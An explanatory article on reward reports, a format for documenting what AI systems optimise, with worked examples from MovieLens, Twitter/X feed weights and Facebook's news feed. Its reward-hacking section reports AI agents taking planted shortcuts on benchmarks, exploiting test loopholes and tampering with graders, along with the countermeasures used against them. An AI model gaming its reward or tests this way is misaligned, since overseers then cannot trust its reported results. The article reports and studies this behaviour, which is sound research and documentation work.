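# Reward Reports: Documenting What an AI System Is Told to Optimise

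## What a reward report is and the vocabulary it uses

A reward report is a regularly revised document in which the people responsible for an AI system record what the system optimises, what information it uses, what they assume about its surroundings, and what effects they have seen since release. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Sarah Dean, Nathan Lambert, Tom Zick and Aaron Snoswell proposed the format in 2022 to fill a gap in existing documentation. A company that releases an AI model may publish a description of the model, and sometimes one of its data, but an outsider who reads both usually still won't know what the running product optimises or how its engineers have changed that target since launch.

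Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) used Facebook's news feed as one of their first examples in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, a short workshop paper. In autumn 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* had published articles based on leaked company documents, some of them about a decision to make the feed favour "meaningful social interactions". The paper recounts that the change increased negative and divisive content, and that Facebook executives knew this and accepted it for the sake of engagement. The company's policies balanced hundreds of parameters, which changed several times a day, and a former employee said that data scientists could no longer trace the bad effects back to the original push for connection. A dated record of the target, with the reasons for each change, might have helped them much more than a flawless description of the ranking model at launch.

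### Origin

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a February 2022 white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They wrote it with policy in mind more than engineering. Their stated audience was trade regulators, standards agencies, and civil society organisations that study the unforeseen effects of AI systems. They hoped that standardised reports would one day form part of a procedure for certifying systems in particular fields.

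*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), an April research paper that added Snoswell as a fifth author, expanded the white paper's outline into a full list of questions. The workshop paper with the Facebook example is a shortened version under the same title, for a meeting at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Gilbert and colleagues revised the long version in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had brought large language models to public attention, and made a chatbot its running example. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society published it later that year.

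### Reinforcement learning in a video app

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions work best. The white paper uses examples about online video to distinguish it from two other kinds of machine learning. In unsupervised learning, a program might group the videos a person has watched, with no built-in measure of which grouping is better. In supervised learning, it might predict how long that person will watch a given video, and engineers can score the prediction for accuracy. In reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly picks a video and registers what happens, and its performance is measured by the total reward it collects.

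Gilbert and colleagues explain the rest of the vocabulary with an imaginary video app. A video starts playing as soon as the user opens the app. The user can swipe to skip it, and if they watch to the end, another starts automatically. The part of the software that picks the videos is the agent, and each pick is an action. The agent's observations are the facts it can measure about the user, such as which videos they watched or skipped, when, and how much of each. The state is the full description of the situation at one moment, or as much of it as is needed to predict what comes next. In some systems the observations cover the whole state, but they seldom do when people are involved. The app can't measure whether its user is tired or has a train to catch, for example.

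A policy is the rule that determines an agent's action from its observations. For a video recommender, someone could write one by hand, such as showing recent videos on the topic a user most often watches to the end. But the user may get bored of that topic, and will never see other topics they would have liked. With reinforcement learning, the designers specify only the policy's general form, a function from viewing history to next video, and choose a reward, a single number the agent receives after each action. Watch time is the natural choice here. The algorithm then tries out videos, measures how long people watch, and adjusts the policy to increase the total. A good algorithm uses some of its picks for exploration, which means trying topics whose appeal it cannot yet estimate, and the rest for exploitation, which means showing what has worked before.

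The environment is the formal model of everything the agent deals with, here the catalogue of videos and the way the user reacts to them. Its dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and an action. The specification is the designer's complete statement of the task, including its states, observations, actions and rewards. The white paper's glossary barely distinguishes "environment" from "specification", but both must be distinguished from the domain, which is the part of real life in which people use the app. The domain includes film-makers who want views and users who are up later than they meant to be. A policy can be optimal for the specified environment and still serve the domain badly. Gilbert and colleagues remark, for example, that Twitter's users presumably do not aim to maximise their time on the site.

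An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it counts the consequences of an action. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car with the objective "minimise travel time". With the same wording, the car will behave quite differently depending on whether its task is to stay in a lane, get through a contested junction or find a route across a city.

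### What the agent maximises

In symbols, the agent looks for a policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^H r_H$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $H$ is the horizon, the last step that counts. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is above 0 and at most 1. Each further step into the future multiplies the reward by $\gamma$ once more, so a small $\gamma$ makes the agent favour earlier rewards. The same policy can earn a different sum on different evenings because of luck, so training in practice aims to maximise the average sum.

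Suppose the video app looks three videos ahead, so that $H = 2$, and the reward is minutes watched. One policy opens with something lurid. The user watches for 5 minutes, then loses interest, and the next two videos hold them for 2 minutes and 1 minute. Another policy opens with something slower and gets 2, then 3, then 4 minutes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the lurid policy scores

$$5 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 1 = 7.61$$

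and the slower one scores

$$2 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 4 = 7.94$$

so the agent prefers the slower one. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the scores are 6.25 and 4.5, and the preference flips. (The two policies tie at a $\gamma$ of about 0.85.) Nothing about the user, the videos or the reward has changed between the two calculations. Somebody on the design team typed in a different constant. Shortening the horizon to a single video would have had the same effect, with 5 minutes against 2. No figure for the accuracy of a model would tell an outsider which constant the team had picked.

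The second formula states an assumption about the environment, which the authors call memorylessness:

$$P(s_{t+1} = s \mid s_0, \dots, s_t, a_0, \dots, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} = s \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The left side is the probability that the next state will be $s$, given every state and action so far. The right side is the same probability given only the present state and action. The equation sets the two equal, which means that earlier states and actions don't help predict the next state once the present state and action are known. An environment with this property is called a Markov decision process. The property is convenient because the best policy can then depend on the present state alone.

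Whether it holds depends on what the designers put into the state. Suppose two users of the app have both just finished a cooking video. The first has watched nine cooking videos in a row and will skip another with probability 0.7. The second has come from football and will skip it with probability 0.2. If the state records only the topic of the last video, both users are in the same state, so the model must give them the same probability. With equal numbers of each kind of user, that would be 0.45, which is wrong for both. The usual fix is to include recent history in the state, $s_t = [o_{t-h}, \dots, o_t]$, where each $o$ is an observation and $h$ is how far back the record goes. A history of ten videos would tell the two users apart, but it would still leave out the train.

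YouTube runs something close to the imaginary app. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes the model that ranks videos on its watch page. The state is the user and the candidate videos, the action is a ranking of those videos, and the reward is a stand-in for the user's long-term satisfaction. Google's engineers build the reward from what users do during a session. Around a hundred signals and combinations of signals could go into it, including watch time, survey responses and retention. The company judges the outcome by separate business metrics, which take days or weeks to come in.

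The engineers have handed much of the redesign of this system to agents built on Google's Gemini language models. People supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. One agent rewrote the reward by multiplying the old formula by a new factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The change raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. Wang and colleagues give the formula before and after, but use placeholders such as "factorA" and "exprC" for most of the components, so readers can tell that the reward changed but not what it was before or exactly what it is now. A reward report would include those details, if a company were willing to publish them.

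### The six parts of the template

The full template of Gilbert and colleagues has 26 entries in six parts. Most entries are open questions for the report's authors to answer in prose.

1. System details: the authors name who runs the system and who wrote the report, the dates over which the reward function applies, and whom to contact.
2. Optimisation intent: they state the system's goal in ordinary language, why they chose to learn a policy from data, which quantities the system pursues, which others people monitor without putting them into the reward, and which failures they already know of.
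3. Institutional interface: they record whose role the system takes over, whose interests it touches, how far anyone can explain its decisions, and how a person can contest them.
4. Implementation: they describe how they built and measured the reward, what they chose as states, observations and actions, which algorithm they use, and how data flow back into training.
5. Evaluation: they present the tests they ran before release, how much those tests reveal about the system in use, and what standards it has to meet.
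6. System maintenance: they commit to a schedule for revisiting the report, name the events that would oblige them to revisit it sooner, and keep a dated list of changes.

For the video app, the second part would list watch time as the quantity the system optimises. It might also list the share of under-eighteens still watching after midnight as a quantity that people monitor but deliberately keep out of the reward. The fourth part would give the discount factor and the length of the viewing history, with reasons for both.

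The template's one-page outline lists a "computation footprint" under the institutional interface, but the detailed questions don't cover it. Lambert and colleagues call the report's ability to evolve alongside a deployed system its most important feature, and they say this is most evident in the sixth part, the list of changes.

### Datasheets and model cards

Reward reports build on two earlier kinds of document. One is the datasheet, proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). It is modelled on the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet, the creators of a dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should and should not use it for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. Gebru and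 colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They found that product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in a separate section, so they dropped that section and spread the questions across the others. They also foresaw trouble with data that change constantly, and suggest that the creators of a data stream might record the number of instances per second instead of a total.

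A model card does the same job for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The most important part is a set of test results broken down by group. The paper's sample card for a smile detector shows that a much larger share of its "smiling" verdicts are wrong for older men than for other groups. The other sample card covers the first and fifth versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", the fifth did better, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should update the card with every release.

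Both formats are still in use. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for writing such documents automatically, pairs model cards with data cards, which are similar to datasheets but lighter, to cover uncertainty about both the model and the data. The white paper compares the reward report with the two older documents in a table, given here in slightly plainer words:

| Document | What it is about | When people write it | Main contents |
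|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The learned model | Afterwards | Recommended use, core metrics, known ethical issues |
| Datasheet | The data | Afterwards | Motivation, composition, collection process, uses |
| Reward report | The optimisation problem | Beforehand and afterwards | Assumptions about the domain, horizon, parts of the specification |

The column on timing is a little unfair to datasheets. Gebru and colleagues ask the creators of a dataset to read through every question before they collect anything, so that they can still change their plans, and to fill in the answers as the work goes on. Mitchell and colleagues' advice to update the card with every release also makes a model card less of a one-off than the table suggests. (Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards would leave out too much, such as why the designers chose a given learning algorithm and what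 evidence would change their minds.)

The difference in subject matter is more solid. An optimisation problem specifies what to maximise or minimise, over what period and by what means, and neither the data nor the model determines these choices. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of route planners, which will suggest different routes from identical traffic models depending on whether they minimise arrival time or fuel. Two such planners could have the same datasheet and nearly the same model card, but their reward reports would differ from the second part onwards.

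### Systems built without reinforcement learning

In 2022, few companies ran their products entirely on reinforcement learning. The white paper acknowledges that many applications instead combined supervised predictions, which engineers occasionally refreshed, with hand-written rules for acting on those predictions. It claims that reward reports suit these systems too.

A news site might predict which article a visitor will click, show the most likely one, and retrain its predictor every night on the day's clicks. Even if nobody calls this reinforcement learning, the system takes actions based on observations, has an objective, and changes its policy using data that its own actions produced. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "human-driven RL" for cases where engineers do by hand what a reinforcement-learning algorithm would do automatically. The research paper makes the claim more formally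 by treating ordinary supervised learning as the special case where the reward is accuracy and the horizon is one step. The long sum above then reduces to its first term, $r_0$, which leaves out any effect of today's choice on tomorrow's visitor.

A system's decisions can change the world even when its designers leave those effects out of the model. Once social media feeds were ranked mainly by predicted clicks, publishers turned to clickbait, and a click became a poorer sign that an article was worth reading. The paper sorts such effects into three kinds of feedback: the system reacts to what it observes, its policy changes with data from use, and the domain changes in response. It argues for applying reward reports broadly because all three can arise whatever method the builders used. When designers leave the effects of a system's decisions out of the model, the paper recommends that the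 report also include an argument for why that is acceptable and a monitoring plan that matches the stakes.

They expect the reports to be most useful where a system learns from data and its actions have clear and automatic results. Software for scheduling school buses often doesn't learn from data. Software that advises doctors doesn't have clear and automatic results, because the doctor decides what to do with the advice, and doctors are more likely to defer to a wrong recommendation when it comes with a paragraph of reasoning. The project's website, Reward Reports, still lists the resemblance between deployed supervised systems and the step-by-step decisions of reinforcement learning among its open questions.

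## How the report records the reward

A reward is usually a stand-in for something the designers can't measure. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, so designers reward a self-driving car for something simpler, such as not hitting things. Second, some rewards come too rarely to teach much. A car rewarded only at the end of a trip without accidents gets no guidance at the first junction. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, and each one is another guess about what good driving consists of. A reward report has to distinguish those guesses from the designers' actual aim.

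### Purpose, performance and oversight

The template's second part, on optimisation intent, starts with the system's purpose in ordinary language. It then lists performance metrics, a heading that covers two different things. Some of these metrics are terms in the reward itself. Engineers use the others to compare two versions of the system and keep the better one, but the system never receives them. Google judges changes to YouTube's ranking this way, using slow business metrics. A separate entry covers oversight metrics, which people monitor but leave out of the reward. The report's writers must explain why they left each one out and why it needs monitoring.

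The example report on DeepMind's game-playing programs, from AlphaGo to MuZero, is an easy case. The programs were meant to play Go and other games at least as well as human experts, and the main performance metric was the share of games won. Gilbert and colleagues list effects on the human players as oversight metrics. Fan Hui, a professional who played AlphaGo in 2015, credited those games with lifting his world ranking from about 600 to 300 in three months. That effect was welcome, but nobody would have wanted AlphaGo to lose games to produce it.

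In most products, designers leave a metric out of the reward because they could no longer rely on it as a check once the system was optimising it. Suppose the designers of the video app added a small penalty to the reward based on the share of under-eighteens still watching after midnight. The app would then accept more late-night viewing whenever the gain in watch time outweighed the penalty. It might also learn to show teenagers duller videos just before midnight and more engaging ones at six in the morning. The metric would improve, but nobody could use it to tell whether teenagers were sleeping.

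A system can be optimised for a metric that isn't in its reward formula. If managers cancel every update that lowers the number of monthly users, that number is a target, even if the reward report doesn't list it as one. A careful report would therefore name the metrics that managers use to decide whether an update goes ahead.

When a reward has several terms, designers using the template also record how they scaled them against one another. These weights determine how much of one good thing the system will give up for another, so two companies with identical lists of metrics can run very different products. Readers also need to know who set the weights. In the example report for a traffic controller, the road's stakeholders agreed on the reward's parameters, while on a commercial platform an engineer may have chosen them. The white paper adds that designers should list the metrics they considered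 and rejected.

### The MovieLens report

MovieLens is a film recommendation site that a research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. Users rate films, the site predicts how they would rate others, and it displays films in order, ten to a page. Gilbert and colleagues wrote its example report themselves, from a history of the site published in 2015. The reward for showing film $i$ to user $u$ is

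$$0.9 \times \text{rank}(\hat{r}_{ui}) + 0.1 \times \text{rank}(p_i)$$

where $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the rating the site predicts and $p_i$ is the number of ratings the film has received from all users in the past ten days. The rank function puts both on the same scale, with 1 for the highest value among all films and 0 for the lowest.

Take film A, with a rank of 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity, and film B, with 0.90 for both. Their scores are

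$$A: \; 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.875$$

$$B: \; 0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.900$$

so B comes first. Before version 4.0 of the site, in November 2014, the reward contained only the predicted rating, and A would have led. A weight of 0.1 sounds like a tie-breaker, but it does more than that. The most popular film can overtake the least popular one from as much as 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, further down the scale of predicted ratings. If the ranks are evenly spaced over the site's roughly 30,000 films, that is a jump of some 3,300 places.

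The report fills in the other entries as follows:

| Kind of entry | MovieLens |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Matching people with films they will like, and supporting research on recommender systems |
| Metrics in the reward | Predicted rating, recent popularity |
| Metrics for comparing models | Accuracy of the predictions, how many suitable films reach the top of the list, variety within a list, popularity |
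| Oversight metrics | Numbers of users, films and ratings, monthly active users, logins per user |

The report gives only one sentence of reasoning for the weights, which is that blending in popularity had been found to improve users' satisfaction. It includes no figures or names, and it doesn't explain why the team chose 0.9 rather than 0.8. The report documents a much smaller decision far better, with enough detail for readers to judge whether the change made sense. Newcomers once had to rate 15 films before they got any recommendations, which took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% gave up. The researchers replaced this requirement with a quick choice between groups of films.

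The changelog has a more serious gap. Its entry for version 4.0 leaves out the popularity term, which changed the reward, though it lists the new rating stars, the choice of recommender models, the end of the 15-film rule and a new source for plot summaries. Readers learn that the reward changed only from a remark under performance metrics. The people who invented the format left this out, so a busy product team could too.

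MovieLens plans only one step ahead, so it doesn't account for how the current page affects later ratings. Gilbert and colleagues defend this by saying that the site isn't meant to change what people watch, and that tastes change mostly for reasons outside it. That seems fair for a small research site. But the popularity term creates a feedback loop. A film near the top of the page gets seen more, so it may get rated more, which raises its popularity and keeps it near the top.

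The site's data could hardly reveal such a loop. Its timestamps record when a user entered a rating, which may be years after they saw the film, and some people enter ratings in batches. Users rate only films they have watched and come across on the site, and the site influences both. They also see the predicted rating first, which may pull their own towards it. Gilbert and colleagues list all these problems and acknowledge that the data are too coarse to detect the effects of feedback. They also report that the site has shown no reward hacking or unexpected behaviour, but this is not very reassuring because nobody could have measured either.

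### Twitter's weights in 2023

A platform with hundreds of millions of users has more at stake in its weights, and Twitter, as X was then called, published some of them. The release of 31 March 2023 revealed a standard system for predicting engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each post, a model estimates how likely this particular reader is to like it, reply to it, and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

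$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, takes the weights from a file in the release. If a retweet counted as 1, a like counted as 0.5, a reply as 27, and a reply that the post's author responded to as 75. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, lists a later version in which Twitter had apparently halved the weight for a reply to 13.5 and left the other three unchanged.

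Cutting the weight of a reply from 27 to 13.5 could reorder a feed. For example, a reader might have two posts waiting, scored only on likes and replies. The first is a photo of a dog, which the reader will like with probability 0.40 and reply to with probability 0.01. The second is a provocative opinion, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02. When a reply is worth 27, the photo scores $0.5 \times 0.40 + 27 \times 0.01 = 0.47$ and the opinion scores $0.5 \times 0.04 + 27 \times 0.02 = 0.56$, so the opinion ranks higher. At 13.5, the scores are 0.335 and 0.29, so the photo ranks higher. The two posts tie when a reply is worth 18.

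An outsider could do this sum only with invented probabilities, because Twitter did not publish the trained models that produce the real ones or the data behind them. People could read Twitter's weights but could not calculate any given post's score.

### What X has published in 2026

In January 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a new codebase for X. The overview in xAI's *x-algorithm* describes a single model that predicts engagement and a final score that is again a weighted combination of the predictions. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the engineers' claim that they had removed every hand-engineered feature. The weights are still chosen by hand, but the release omits their values. Researchers told Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the code was little use for understanding how X works.

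Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X released the working weights and the code that filters posts on 13 August 2026. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* reports that the published code had grown to ten to fifteen times its previous size, and that X was also introducing a tool to tell users whether X had limited the visibility of their posts.

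*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by someone who went through the code with AI's help, describes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. With these weights, the dog from the earlier example scores 0.25 and the opinion 0.12.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not actual likes and reports. Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like contributes $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ and the report subtracts $0.0001 \times 234 = 0.0234$, so the two nearly cancel. According to a comment in X's code, rare actions need large weights to have any influence. People who saw the list soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Readers would be likely to make the same mistake if a reward report gave the weights without the typical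 frequency of each action.

The order of posts also depends on multipliers applied to the weighted sum. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the reader doesn't follow by 0.75. If one author has several posts being ranked, the first keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5% of it, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. These multipliers reflect preferences about what people should see as much as the weights do, so they belong in the same entry.

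The code includes a fuller explanation of one change. When a reader and a poster follow each other, X adds 15 to the weight of a reply to the poster's original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. If both posts in the example came from such friends, the opinion would again score higher, by 0.42 to 0.40. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the reason in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026). He said the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of rage bait in people's feeds, because angry replies also counted, and that boosting friends' posts had reduced rage bait to about a tenth of its earlier level. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but it is a fourfold increase. Outsiders could catch the discrepancy only because X had published the code.

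The weights have kept changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on successive releases by a user, Mick, tracks the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79. Measured against a reply to a friend's post, still worth 20, the penalty rose from 2.2 to 2.8. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling all of them would change nothing. A changelog should therefore give every weight at each date, not just the one that changed.

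Some of the system remains private. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the trained model, the advertising auction, the instructions given to an AI content checker, and several severity cutoffs that X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99. Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check this.

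### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook ran into the trouble with replies in 2018, when it changed its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", a purpose few people would object to. Software can't recognise a meaningful interaction directly, so Facebook had to rank posts by signs of one, such as the comments they were likely to attract. Gilbert and colleagues use the case to show how much depends on the choice of objective. They note that the same predictive models have vastly different effects depending on whether they are used to promote posts likely to get many likes or posts likely to get long comments.

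A long comment may be congratulations from a friend or a tirade from a stranger, which may help explain why the change spread so much divisive material. "Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead", a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, covered the change.

A reward report in 2018 would have put the purpose, connection between people, directly above the metrics that stood in for it. That might have prompted someone to ask for an oversight metric, such as the share of comments that were hostile. The report would not have forced anyone to act on the result, and executives who accepted the harm for the sake of engagement would presumably still have accepted it, but it would have been harder for them to claim later that nobody knew.

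### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In reward hacking, a system scores well on its reward in a way the designer did not want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, explains it through proxies: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passed tests for working code, and training reinforces whatever scores well on the stand-in. The white paper compares it to King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. Its own example is an agent that has to get through a maze, with the reward

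$$r = -\lVert x_t - x_d \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the agent's position and $x_d$ is the exit. At 3 metres from the exit the reward is −9, at 1 metre it is −1, and at the exit it is 0. The designer wants the agent to solve the maze, but the formula contains only distance. If the agent can walk around the outside, it will collect the same reward at the exit without solving anything.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The white paper applies the law mainly to cases where other agents learn to respond strategically, which can make attempts to control a metric backfire. On X, a ranking system that learns to serve infuriating posts because they attract replies is hacking its reward, while users who end every post with "agree or disagree?" are an example of Goodhart's law. The difference matters for the reward report because an engineer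 can look for the hack by studying what the system has learned, but the users' tricks are exogenous feedback, which shows up only in the domain after release.

The template's entry for known failure modes covers earlier cases of reward hacking or misalignment in the same field, and how the present system avoids them. For a feed that rewards replies, the obvious first item would be Facebook's experience in 2018. The example reports use the entry more loosely. The one on DeepMind's programs describes the fourth game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo lost after it underestimated the importance of Lee's move 78 and then played a run of poor moves. The reward was for winning, which was exactly what DeepMind wanted, so this was a failure of search.

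*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains better material for such an entry. Beam's developers were training a model to fix software and rewarded patches that passed a set of tests. A model trained this way can cheat by tampering with the program that grades its work, so they ran each patch in a separate environment. It can also look up the answer in the project's later history, so they deleted that history. They had another model inspect the patches that passed, and gave zero reward to any it judged to be a successful hack. Finally, they looked for faults in the tests, such as different grades for nearly identical patches or hidden tests with requirements that the task never mentioned. These checks supply the loopholes and remedies that belong in the template. A complete entry would also include how many hacks the developers caught, so that readers could tell whether the model exploited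 a loophole rarely or often.

### Removing terms to see what they do

Designers can also look for problems before they happen by running an ablation study, in which they remove one part of the reward, retrain the system, and compare its behaviour with and without that part. If a feed trained without the reply term contains far fewer quarrels and about as much of everything else, the reply term was probably causing the quarrels.

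For a simple ranking formula, the first step in finding a term's effect is to recalculate the scores without it. Without the popularity term in MovieLens, film A ranks above film B again. Without the reply term on X, the dog post outscores the opinion post by 0.20 to 0.02. These calculations hold the predictions fixed. On a live platform, people would see different posts, react differently and write different things, and the model would retrain on all of that. The calculations therefore show how removing the term changes the first page, but measuring the effect after a month requires an experiment.

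Ablation can also mislead when two terms overlap. Twitter's 2023 formula rewarded replies and, separately, replies that the author responded to. Removing only one might change little because the other still favours the same argumentative posts, so an engineer could conclude that neither term mattered. The white paper therefore recommends that designers document the procedure: the planning horizon they used, the metrics they included or rejected, and why.

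Even a careful ablation may leave several workable rewards without showing which to choose. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that washes dishes. The designer might be building a dishwasher, which needs only some measurable definition of a clean plate and may change how the whole kitchen is used. Or they might be teaching a child to wash up, where the task stays the same and the child gets steady feedback. Both can produce clean plates, so an experiment can't settle the choice. It depends on how much the designer is entitled to rearrange the kitchen.

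### How common reward hacking is

Reward hacking is common in recent AI agents when they get the chance. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, which were planted flaws that an agent could exploit to get a high score without doing the work properly. Two judges examined the final submissions. Five of the seven agents took a shortcut more than half the time, and the rate was 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 and 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a prompt about the validity of results reduced the rate of shortcuts by only 6.2 percentage points. Newer models than these are now in use.

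The rate also depended heavily on the task. It was 82.5% for tasks where the same entities appeared in both training and test data, and 16.3% for a classification task whose data contained no real signal. The test shows that agents will often take a shortcut when one is available, but it can't show how often they come across one in ordinary work.

For a similar reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, warns against pooling rates from different tests. It cites one benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The 23-fold increase suggests that the extra training encouraged this behaviour, but it comes from one family of models under one set of rules. The survey recommends reporting whether the model could inspect the tests, how many runs there were, how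 the testers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole. These four details would fit easily into a known-failure-modes entry, where a percentage would mean little without them.

Methods for measuring reward hacking are still immature. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), testers often rely on a language model to read an agent's reasoning afterwards and decide whether it cheated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts remedies into three groups. Developers can replace a single score with more detailed signals, limit how far training moves the system from where it started, or update the evaluator throughout training so that the system can't keep exploiting the evaluator's blind spots. The third remedy is hard to document because the reward keeps changing, so no single formula describes it.

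### Does publishing the weights help people cheat?

Companies can reasonably object that if they publish what a system rewards, people will exploit it. Two weeks after X released its weights, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians and marketers what native video, reply loops and link penalties meant for promoting their work. Mick reports that by November X had added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says predicted replies to a labelled post no longer count towards its rank, but one switch is missing from the public code, and Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active.

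Secrecy gives weaker protection than the objection assumes. Publishers learned to write clickbait by watching which headlines did well, without ever seeing a formula. A weight also shows only which reactions the platform values, not how to provoke them. A musician who learns that a copied link counts forty times as much as a like still has to make something that people want to pass on. If the easiest way to earn a high score is to post rubbish, the reward has a flaw that outsiders would have found eventually, and publishing the reward mostly means they find it sooner.

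Some details are riskier to disclose than others, which is an argument for giving different readers different versions. The public could see the purpose, the list of metrics and their rough order of importance. Regulators and auditors under a duty of confidentiality could also see the exact weights, the thresholds for detecting spam and the history of changes. This would suit the white paper's intended readers, who range from regulators to civil society groups. X already does something similar by publishing its weights but redacting its severity cutoffs. A spam threshold is a good candidate for secrecy, because a spammer who knows it can stay just below it.

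Exact weights are a harder case, because amateurs have done much of the useful checking. An unpaid blogger explained why a report doesn't cancel 468 likes, and a user working with an AI model tracked the penalty for "not interested" through five values in four months. If the numbers went only to a regulator, its staff would have to do that work for every platform after every release.

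## How the report records features, actions and environment

Two systems with the same reward can behave very differently if one can observe or do more than the other. A video app may learn to save its most gripping videos for midnight, but only if it knows the time. Designers record these choices in three entries of Gilbert and colleagues' template. The environment details cover the states, observations and actions, which changes in the world the optimisation takes into account and which it leaves out, and any gap between the modelled world and the real one. The measurement details cover how designers measure each quantity, whether the method has changed, when the measurements are valid and what might bias them. The data-flow entry covers how they collect and store data, how often they retrain the system and why, and what data they filter out or reweight.

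### What a traffic controller can observe and do

The example report on a traffic controller has the most detailed environment entry. The deployment is imaginary, but it is based on real simulation software called Project Flow. The controller is meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves near a freeway exit in Oakland, California. It works through connected self-driving cars, which subscribe to it over the mobile network as they enter the controlled stretch of road.

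For each subscribed car, the controller observes six numbers: the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, the gaps to them in seconds, the car's lane and its own speed. Its action is to recommend an acceleration for each car. The cars control themselves and may not follow a recommendation exactly, so the designers add random noise to the actions in simulation. This assumes that the deviations are random, which would be wrong if, for example, one manufacturer's cars always braked a little later than recommended.

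This entry is concrete enough for an outsider to check against the rest of the report. According to an earlier part, the controller also recommends lanes, but the environment entry lists only accelerations. The report also gives the number of 0.2-second steps in an hour of simulated driving as 1,800, but the correct number is 18,000. Neither error matters here because the deployment is imaginary, but a safety regulator reviewing a real one would want to know whether the software can tell a car to change lanes.

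### Environment and domain

The six numbers, the recommended accelerations and 800 metres of simulated road make up the environment. The domain is the real freeway and the streets it leads to, with their buses, motorcycles and residents. To get from one to the other, the designers have to replace real drivers with a formula. They use a standard one, the Intelligent Driver Model, which in slightly simplified notation gives a driver's acceleration as

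$$a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the speed they would choose on an empty road, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the gap they want, and $a$ the strongest acceleration they would use. The exponent $\delta$ sets how the acceleration falls as the driver nears $v_0$. With $\delta = 4$, a driver at half their preferred speed with twice the gap they want accelerates at $a(1 - 0.0625 - 0.25)$, or about $0.69a$. That is 1.03 metres per second squared for a car with $a = 1.5$ and 0.34 for a loaded lorry with $a = 0.5$.

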